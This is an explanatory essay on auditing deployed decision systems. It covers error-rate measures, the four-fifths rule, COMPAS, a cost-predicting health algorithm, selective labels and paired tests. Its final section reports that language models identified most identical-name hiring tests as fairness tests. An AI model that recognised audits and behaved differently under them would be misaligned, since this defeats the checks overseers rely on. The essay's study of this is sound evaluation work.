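# Auditing deployed decision systems: how they fail, and for whom

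## What an audit of a decision system is, and the two ways it can fail

A decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, together with the staff and rules that act on its output. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, welfare agencies to choose whose claim to investigate, hospitals to choose who gets extra care, and criminal courts to judge who is likely to be arrested again. An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated question or standard, and it ends in a report. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines, whether it built the system or only uses it.

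Typically the software turns a person's record into a score. The organisation picks a threshold, the system flags everyone who scores above it, and a member of staff decides what to do about each flag. Lowering the threshold flags more people even if the software stays the same. Staff who accept every flag will produce different outcomes from staff who check each one. An auditor therefore has to examine the threshold and the staff as well as the software.

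An audit that tests only a system's formula can miss faults in its data or in how people use it. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), a study of four well-known audits, illustrates this with a coin. Statistics teachers like to ask students to work out whether a coin is biased, but a biased coin is very hard to make. When tosses are biased, the cause is usually how someone throws the coin, so an auditor who examines only the coin will find nothing wrong. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to face a new charge, is a real example. In 2016, reporters from the news organisation ProPublica found that judges interpreted the scores differently in different contexts, and that some of the criminal records behind the scores contained mistakes. Testing the scoring formula alone would have revealed neither problem.

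### Who does the audit

*AI Auditing*, by Head and Metaxa, traces audits of this kind to field tests that activists began in the 1940s. People of different races asked for the same housing or jobs and compared the answers they got.

The auditee can audit itself. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal auditors see the most and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public rarely learns what they found or whether anyone acted on it, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the auditing field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues. A client can also audit a system it buys. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public agency that checks a product for bias as part of procurement. Finally, an outside party with no contract with the auditee can audit the system, as ProPublica did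 with COMPAS. Outsiders are the most independent, but they often lack access to the auditee's code or internal data.

Researchers call these first-, second- and third-party audits, but disagree about where to put a contractor whom the auditee pays. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call that contractor's work a second-party audit, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). *Outsider Oversight* uses the term only for the client's side of a contract, and notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party. The disagreement has practical consequences. Pymetrics, which screens job candidates with psychological games, paid university researchers to audit its system and then described them in its advertising as third parties.

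It is safer to ask who paid for the audit, who set its scope and what the auditor could see. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) separates access from independence, and proposes the term "black box audit" for an outside audit done without inside information. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access to the system. That requirement would exclude ProPublica's work on COMPAS, and a tidier definition probably doesn't justify that.

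### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a welfare agency uses a system to pick claims for a fraud check. There are 1,000 claimants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Someone later establishes the truth about every claim, which real auditors can seldom do, and finds that 100 were fraudulent, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property the system looks for, is therefore 10% in both groups.

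| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (fraudulent, flagged) | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| False positives (honest, flagged) | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| False negatives (fraudulent, not flagged) | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| True negatives (honest, not flagged) | 710 | 162 | 872 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Several rates follow from these counts. In the formulas TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the four kinds of outcome in the table.

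| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 80/800 = 10% | 24/200 = 12% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/720 = 1.4% | 18/180 = 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 14/20 = 70% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 18/24 = 75% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 10/800 = 1.25% | 18/200 = 9% |

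In group B's column, the figures 10%, 75% and 9% all describe the same 18 honest people, but each uses a different denominator. The false positive rate is an honest claimant's chance of being investigated. The false discovery rate is the proportion of files on a caseworker's desk that belong to honest people. The false positive share measures the burden on the group as a whole. A figure of "10% false positives" is therefore of little use to a reader unless the audit also gives the denominator.

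Another measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It comes from US employment law, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) used it in the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. If 10% of men pass a test and 5% of women do, the ratio is 0.5 and the test breaks the rule. If 8% of women pass, the ratio is 0.8 and the test just meets it. The EEOC called this a "rule of thumb" and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

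SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2-1, on 8 December 2026, and covered the four-fifths rule. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Before the vote, the National Law Review noted the EEOC's statement that the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The ratio is still used, for instance in New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools.

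Selection is a benefit in hiring, so the concern is for the group with the lower selection rate, whereas in a fraud check it is a burden and the concern is for the group with the higher rate. The ratio is calculated the same way in both cases. If group A's rate is 10% and group B's is 12%, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

### What a single verdict hides

The invented system is right about 948 of 1,000 people, an accuracy of 94.8%, and it meets the four-fifths rule. An auditor who judged it only on these two usual headline figures would pass it.

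But group B has 32 of the 52 errors, even though it has only a fifth of the claimants. An honest person in group B is about seven times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group A. The system also misses 14 of the 20 fraudulent claims in group B. It is right for 84% of the group, while flagging nobody would be right for 90%. The overall figure hides these failures because group A is four times as large, and because most people in both groups are honest claimants whom the system correctly leaves alone.

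Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the system makes. Another system could flag no honest claimants, miss 52 of the 100 fraudulent claims, and have the same accuracy of 94.8%. The agency would lose money under that system, but nobody would face a wrongful investigation.

Staff decisions also affect the outcome. Suppose caseworkers review the flags before opening an investigation, and drop half of the mistaken ones in group A and none in group B. Only 5 honest people in group A now face an investigation, and the gap between the groups grows from about seven times to about fourteen. An auditor who tested only the software would get the same results as before.

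*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* makes a decent case that an external audit has to end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. An agency deciding whether to switch a system on does need a yes or a no, but an auditor can give it both the verdict and the table behind it. The agency will need the table to repair the system, because a "fail" would not show that the problem is in group B, where the system both flags honest people and misses fraud.

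### Two meanings of a failed audit

People use "the audit failed" to mean two opposite things. Sometimes they mean that the audit found and reported harm, as it did at Amazon, and sometimes that it missed harm that was there. The Amazon audit worked, so it is clearer to say that the system failed the audit, and to keep "the audit failed" for audits that miss harm.

The same records can lead to either kind of failure, depending on what the auditor measures. An auditor who checks only the fraud system's accuracy and impact ratio will pass it and miss the harm, which means the audit has failed. If another auditor calculates the false positive rate for each group, they will find the harm and the system will fail the audit. A reader who sees only the word "pass" can't tell whether the system is sound or the auditor measured the wrong thing.

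An audit's scope matters as much as its choice of measure. HireVue, another company that screens job candidates, hired an auditing firm, which found no bias. Geiger and colleagues point out that HireVue did not let the audit cover its most controversial features, facial analysis and predictions of employee performance. The clean result is therefore no evidence about whether those features harmed anyone.

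### Four audits and what they settled

Even a competent audit may leave the people who asked for it dissatisfied. Geiger and colleagues distinguish between using an audit to settle a matter of fact (is this system biased, yes or no?) and using it to open up a matter of concern, where people still disagree about what the question is. They judge four audits on whether each satisfied stakeholders' concerns, either by finding no problem or by finding one that the company then fixed, and on whether it made the public better able to hold companies and institutions to account.

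| Case | Main finding | Satisfied concerns? | Built public accountability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades (face classification) | High accuracy for lighter-skinned men, low for darker-skinned women | Yes | Yes |
| COMPAS (risk of a new charge) | Black defendants about twice as likely to be wrongly labelled future criminals | No | Partly |
| pymetrics (job screening) | No bias beyond the four-fifths threshold | No | Yes |
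| ShotSpotter (gunshot detection) | Company resisted a full audit | No | Yes |

The accountability test is lenient. ShotSpotter meets it partly because the company's secrecy motivated activists. All four cases also drew wide public attention, so they are poor evidence of what an ordinary audit achieves. Head and Metaxa, citing other research, say that only some audits lead to anyone being held to account.

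Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, comes closest to a plain success. It tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised to improve, and a follow-up two years later found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems originally audited. Head and Metaxa add that services improved only where the auditors had contacted the company, which is decent evidence that the audit caused the improvement. The audit did not help critics who objected to any police use of face recognition, because they did not want a more accurate product.

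Much of the dispute over COMPAS was about which rate to use. ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates. The developer, Northpointe, replied that these were the wrong measures, and that a given score should mean the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both demands sound fair, but in general no system can meet both when base rates differ between groups. Computer scientists wrote many papers about that conflict, and COMPAS stayed in use. Still, many people first learned from ProPublica that courts used such software.

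Pymetrics passed its audit, but the audit itself was then disputed. Company employees co-authored the published paper. The auditors assumed that the games measure something relevant to the job, and they did not test outcomes for intersectional groups such as Black women. The conference that published the paper later introduced rules on disclosing financial ties and conflicts of interest.

Two plausible percentages for the same system can be far apart, as they are for ShotSpotter. The company places microphones in neighbourhoods and alerts the police to sounds like gunfire. It advertises 97% accuracy, though one city's contract guarantees only 80%. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, reviewed 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no reported crime. That figure resembles a false discovery rate but isn't quite one, because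 someone may have fired a gun even where officers filed no report. This objection, raised in a report the company commissioned, is fair, and it would apply to any outside audit of the system because nobody has an independent record of every shot.

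## Deciding what counts as an error and what each error costs

Before counting errors, an auditor has to choose the outcome to judge the system against. Usually this has to be something an organisation recorded, such as arrests in place of crimes, or medical spending in place of illness. The recorded outcome can differ from the one people care about, and it can differ more for one group than for another. If the auditor overlooks this, even very precise error rates may measure the wrong errors.

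### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer patients with complex illnesses care programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

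The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted what their care would cost. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker. This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, and worse relations between Black patients and the health system, explain the lower spending.

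A simulation estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Neither percentage is a Black patient's chance of being selected.

The simulation that produced the 46.5% used patients' actual health in the year in question. Real software would have to predict that health, so the figure is also not a forecast of what better software would achieve. When the researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group, compared with 14.1% for a model trained the same way to predict cost. A realistic change of target therefore nearly doubled the share.

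An audit that compared scores with actual costs would have passed the original software. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A given score therefore meant roughly the same spending for both groups, as the developer had designed it to. But if the software correctly predicted low spending for a very sick Black patient, an auditor who uses cost as the truth will count that patient as a true negative, while an auditor who uses illness will count the same patient as a false negative.

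Doctors did not make up for much of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the rate doctors enrolled patients from that band, would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance.

An auditor can guard against this kind of mistake by writing down the programme's goal next to the recorded outcome and asking what could make the two differ for one group. If another measure of the goal exists, as the blood tests did here, the comparison is worth repeating with that measure. In criminal justice, the difference is between crimes committed and arrests recorded. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and a system that predicts arrests will rate them as more dangerous.

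### The dispute over COMPAS

Even people who agree on the outcome can disagree about which errors to compare. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica story, opens with a false positive, Brisha Borden, and a false negative, Vernon Prater. In 2014 Borden, a Black 18-year-old in Florida, and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, stole $86 worth of tools and was given a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

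Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters also obtained scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted a medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the percentages are calculated from them. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest within two years. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.

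| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates, and Northpointe based its reply on the PPV. A flag meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read it the same way for both. Other critics of ProPublica made a similar point about the individual scores from 1 to 10. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the data and confirmed both sides' figures. A given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for each race, and the error rates differed widely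 between the races at every threshold.

Both sides were right because they were answering different questions. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely the system is to label them dangerous anyway, and that depended heavily on race. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to be arrested again, which varied little by race.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it doesn't change this picture much. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building the dataset raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the base rates and PPVs, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

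### Why the two demands conflict

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who truly have the property is pN, and the system flags a share of them called the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the false negative rate. That gives

TP = TPR × pN.

PPV is TP / (TP + FP), and rearranging this gives the number of people wrongly flagged:

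FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate (FPR) divides that number by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the property. Substituting for TP, the N cancels and leaves

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a system works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people each, with a PPV and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
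|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 250 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| People without the property | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |

The group with the lower base rate has half as many wrongly flagged people and more people without the property. As a result, a person without the property is three times as likely to be flagged in the other group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system catches the same share of people with the property in each.

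Different base rates account for about 16 of the 21 percentage points in the COMPAS gap. If both races had the PPV (0.61) and true positive rate (0.63) that ProPublica's counts give for all defendants, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later arrested than of the white defendants who were. The base rates count arrests, so they already include any bias in policing.

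### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova used this formula to show that if base rates differ, an imperfect system with equal PPVs can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a version for scores expressed as probabilities, using three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, meaning that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the property. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and it can come very close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those two cases.

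The proofs don't show which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The proofs apply equally to scores that people assign, so they aren't a reason to prefer human judgement.

The impossibility results also don't justify every gap between groups. In the invented fraud check, both groups have the same base rate, so no theorem makes group B's higher false positive rate unavoidable. The system works less well for group B, and an auditee who cites the impossibility results to defend it is misusing them.

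Even when base rates do differ, the size of the gap can vary a lot. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They added up the gaps in calibration and in average score, weighted by how many people each gap affects and how mixed the groups are there, and proved that

weighted sum of gaps = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the property − its share of people without it).

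A developer who halves the squared error therefore halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, which is exactly zero for the invented fraud check, so an audit still needs to report the individual gaps.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that few organisations need exact equality. They allowed PPV and each error rate to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, and found many combinations that satisfy the formula when base rates are less than 20 points apart. In ProPublica's data, the base rates are 12 points apart. At those base rates, a PPV of 66% and a true positive rate of 50% for Black defendants would give a false positive rate of about 27%, and a PPV of 61% and a true positive rate of 55% for white defendants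 would give about 23%.

That only shows the numbers are consistent, and such a system would flag fewer of the people later arrested than COMPAS did. Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, but their method already had the true outcomes when it selected people. Their results show that a nearly fair selection often exists, but not whether anyone could find it before the outcomes are known.

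There are other ways to ease the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, a score can stay calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that fewer false positives need not mean more false negatives, because better prediction can reduce both.

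### Choosing a measure from the harm

Since a system usually can't do well on every measure, someone has to decide which matters most. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) argues that publishing every measure doesn't avoid this decision, because a reader still has to judge whether the results are acceptable. The best guide is the harm each error does. An auditor can list who is harmed, how badly, and whether anyone can put it right.

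| Decision | Someone wrongly flagged | Someone wrongly missed | Compare first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble loses their freedom, and nobody can give that time back | Someone may become the victim of a new crime | False positive rate |
| Welfare fraud check | An honest claimant faces an investigation and perhaps a stopped payment. The agency can repay the money but can't undo an eviction | Taxpayers lose money, and the agency may recover some of it | False positive rate |
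| Extra medical care | A healthier patient takes a place, which the hospital can reassign | A sick patient goes without care and may get permanently worse | False negative rate |
| Extra help for students | A student who is doing fine uses an adviser's time and may feel stigmatised | A struggling student gets no help, and the adviser doesn't know | False negative rate |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. It favours equal false positive rates for detention and suggests equal false negative rates for screening that leads to a second look. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it puts calibration first. A fraud check also leads to a second look, but that second look is itself the burden, so the false positive rate matters more. A city that builds a welfare check has to make this choice, as Amsterdam did.

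Some errors are also much harder to notice than others. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that warns universities about struggling students, observes that advisers never see the students the software misses, whereas a wrongly flagged student can tell the adviser that nothing is wrong. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many struggling students are missed. The study also treats "successful" as the positive prediction, so its "false positive" is a struggling student whom the software missed. An auditor should always describe in words what each error is.

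Comparing selection rates alone can point towards a harmful policy. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe lending simulations in which the lender approved equal shares of each group. In many runs, people in the disadvantaged group received loans they couldn't repay, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have.

Common fairness measures make assumptions about how much harm each error does. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) makes these assumptions explicit for decisions where rejection is the harm. If every rejection is equally harmful, equal treatment means equal selection rates. If only the rejection of someone who would have succeeded counts as harm, equal treatment means roughly equal false negative rates. An auditor must also decide whether to judge a system by the gap between groups or by the harm to the worst-off group. In the fraud check, raising group A's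 false positive rate to group B's 10% would close the gap without helping anyone in group B, which is called levelling down.

### A weighted example

Once the auditor has a rough cost for each error, the calculation is short:

total cost = (false positives × cost of each) + (false negatives × cost of each).

The invented welfare agency's current system is as accurate as the more cautious one, which flags no honest claimants and misses 52 frauds. Suppose investigating an honest claimant costs the agency $500 in staff time and the claimant $2,000 in lost income, advice and stress. Suppose also that each missed fraud costs the agency $1,500, after subtracting the cost of the investigation it didn't carry out.

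| | Current system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agency | 28 × $500 + 24 × $1,500 = $50,000 | 52 × $1,500 = $78,000 |
| Cost to honest claimants | 28 × $2,000 = $56,000 | $0 |
| Total | $106,000 | $78,000 |

An agency that counts only its own costs will keep the current system, but the cautious system is better if claimants' costs are included. The $2,000 is a guess, but the auditor doesn't need an exact figure, because the cautious system is better whenever a wrongful investigation costs the claimant more than $1,000. Asking claimants whether they lost more or less than that is much easier than asking for a precise value.

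The total still doesn't show how the cost is split between the groups. Group B has 18 of the 28 wrongly flagged people, so its members bear $36,000 of the claimants' $56,000. The average cost is $180 per person in group B and $25 per person in group A. The cost of missed fraud doesn't belong in this comparison because the agency bears it, whichever group the undetected fraud came from.

Cost ratios borrowed from elsewhere can have drastic consequences. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If a false negative costs r times as much, flagging anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + r) minimizes the expected cost. The threshold is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and 6% for a ratio of 15. In ProPublica's data, 31% of the defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk had a new arrest. So if a flag meant detention,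 even the lower ratio would justify detaining the typical "low risk" defendant. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks the estimates understate the harm of wrongly locking someone up.

### When the purpose itself is in dispute

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, object that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective may certify an unjust policy. A welfare agency could make equal errors for every group and still enforce a punitive rule. They call this risk "bias laundering". Officials turn a political choice into a technical target, auditors test the system against that target, and the policy is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit, even if the auditors are honest.

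*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that the choice of measure is also political, and that a firm paid by the organization it audits will be under pressure to choose measures that organization can pass. The post's account of the health algorithm is unreliable (it describes a mortality score for palliative care), but the argument doesn't depend on that example.

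The health study is a good counterexample to part of this, because the researchers did challenge the target. They compared the scores with the care programme's purpose and found that the developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mix of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

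But the programme's goal of helping the sickest patients was uncontroversial, and only the proxy for it was wrong. When people object to the goal itself, for instance because they think an agency shouldn't run automated fraud checks at all, error rates cannot settle the objection. Ragnedda and Ruiu are right about this, and an auditor who has examined only the errors should not imply that the policy is justified.

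Their fairly modest remedy is to add four questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gets the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. A weighted comparison helps to answer the question about errors. To find out who defined the problem, an auditor has to ask who chose the target, what stand-ins the system uses, and what alternatives the institution considered, including not automating the decision. An auditor with no power to change the policy can still publish the answers.

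## Choosing the evidence: real records, test cases and missing group information

After deciding which errors to compare, an auditor needs cases in which to count them. These can come from records of real decisions, pairs of test cases that differ in one attribute, or made-up data. Only real records give direct evidence of who bears a system's errors, but they often lack the true outcome for people the system passed over, and the race or sex of many others.

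| Evidence | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of real decisions | Whom the system selected, and who bore the errors that someone checked | Errors among people nobody checked | The auditee's decisions, outcomes and group labels |
| Paired test cases | Whether changing one attribute changes the decision | How many real people the system harms, and harm that comes through other attributes | Permission or ability to submit cases and see the results |
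| Made-up data | How the software treats the kinds of people in the data | Any real pattern that the data's maker left out | The ability to submit cases, and sometimes real data to copy |

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A welfare agency usually investigates only the claims its system flags, so it never learns which of the other claims were fraudulent. Lenders and employers have the same problem because they see outcomes only for the people they lend to or hire. Researchers call this selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an auditor can still calculate selection rates, which don't depend on outcomes, but can't directly calculate measures that do.

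If the invented agency from the earlier sections investigated only flagged claims, its records would look like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraudulent | 70 | 6 |
| Flagged, honest | 10 | 18 |
| Not flagged, truth unknown | 720 | 176 |

These records are enough to calculate the false discovery rates, 12.5% and 75%. They also give a minimum for the false positive rate. Group B has at most 18 + 176 = 194 honest claimants, so its rate is at least 18/194, or 9.3%, which is close to the true 10%. But the false negative rate could be almost anything, because nobody checked the 896 claims that include the missed frauds.

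To find them, the agency can check a random sample of those claims. Suppose it checks half, 360 in group A and 88 in group B, and finds 5 frauds in A and 7 in B. Doubling these counts gives estimates of 10 and 14 missed frauds. The estimated false negative rates are then 10/80 = 12.5% for A and 14/20 = 70% for B, which match the true rates.

A real sample would rarely be exactly right. In group B, about 95% of samples this size would contain between 4 and 10 frauds, giving a false negative rate between 57% and 77%. Nearly all samples in group A would give a rate between 5% and 19%, so the gap between the groups would still be obvious. But the sample puts 436 honest people through a check, many more than the 28 whom the system wrongly flags. An agency would probably want a smaller sample or a lighter check, and accept a less precise answer.

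Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017 by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency into a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. A model chose 5,082 of these cases, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men. Its selections were nearly as accurate for women as for men, so an auditor who saw only the cases it selected might have concluded that women make more mistakes on their applications.

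The random sample ruled that out, because women in it made no more mistakes than men. Among parents with no mistakes, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged. The model also missed men's mistakes more often than women's. The data don't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud, but that doesn't affect the comparison of wrongly flagged parents, since someone who made no mistake should not face an investigation.

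For three years, the agency refused to give the reporters these records. The reporters eventually obtained the data from a supervisory body that had used it for a 2018 report. It came in five versions, each broken down by a single characteristic, so they couldn't check how the model treated women with a foreign background. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency later suspended the model after the country's data protection authority intervened.

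The UK also checks some unflagged cases. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses software that screens requests for early benefit payments. Staff review a random sample of requests that the software rated low risk, mixed with high-risk ones, without being told which are which. This is a good precaution because a reviewer who knows that a case was flagged may look harder for fraud.

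But the department's published comparisons between groups cover only the flagged requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. As in Sweden, these two facts don't show how common fraud is in each group or whose fraud the model misses. The department could use its low-risk sample to estimate both, if the sample is large enough to split by nationality.

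Lending is harder to audit than fraud checks because whether a claim is fraudulent doesn't depend on anyone checking it, while someone who never got a loan has no repayment record. A lender could approve a few rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a popular alternative called reject inference, in which lenders estimate the missing outcomes from other data. They usually assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar records. This assumption may be wrong if loan officers rejected people for reasons they didn't write down, and an auditor can't tell from the accepted loans alone.

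### Paired test cases

Paired tests avoid the problem of missing outcomes. In a typical test, researchers send employers two equivalent CVs, one with a name common among Black Americans and one with a name common among white Americans. If employers respond differently to the two sets of names across many such pairs, the names must be the cause, because the researchers made the applicants equally qualified. An outsider can run the same test on software without seeing any of the auditee's records.

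Writing the pairs by hand is slow, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes having language models write them. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Their example has 100 base candidates and nine variants, which signal attributes such as sex, age or disability. They included candidates unsuitable for the job to test whether an attribute could wrongly promote someone as well as wrongly demote them.

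A language model told to change a candidate's sex may also make the candidate sound more or less qualified. The two CVs in the pair then differ in two ways, and the auditor can't tell which difference changed the score. Yashwant and colleagues try to prevent this by writing a neutral CV first and then telling the model to keep the qualifications fixed. Having a person compare a sample of the pairs would also be sensible.

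Even a perfect paired test can miss serious harm. The health software that predicted cost did not use race, so a paired test that changed only race would have found no difference in scores. The software disadvantaged Black patients because their real records differed from white patients' records, and a paired test removes those differences. Paired tests also can't give the false positive rate for a real population, since that depends on how many people resemble each test case.

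### A paired test of five language models

The way an auditor presents the cases can also affect the result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, language models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

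The study used 12 applications in each field and put 40 names on each one, five for each combination of sex and one of four racial groups. Five language models then judged the applications by scoring them from 1 to 5, by giving a yes or no, and by ranking four candidates. This took 40,726 requests in all.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When the models rated hiring applications one at a time, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, which was about half of what the earlier study found and not significant after the correction.

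The order of the candidates had at least as large an effect. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, whereas the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so this comparison does not fully support the abstract's conclusion that audit verdicts reflect how the audit was built more than demographic bias. Still, an auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake a position effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

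The researchers also ran a version in which the four candidates were identical except for their names. The models ranked all four equally every time, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models described 89% of these tests as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality to get useful rankings, and the models then recognised only 2% as fairness tests.

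One of the study's own checks nearly produced a false finding because the schedule that matched names to applications gave Black names weaker ones. The researchers were testing whether rewording the instructions changed the ratings. Under one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, but their baseline averages were already 2.96 and 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the apparent penalty for Black names fell from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.01. They then ran a new version that gave every group the same applications, which confirmed that the rewording had no detectable effect.

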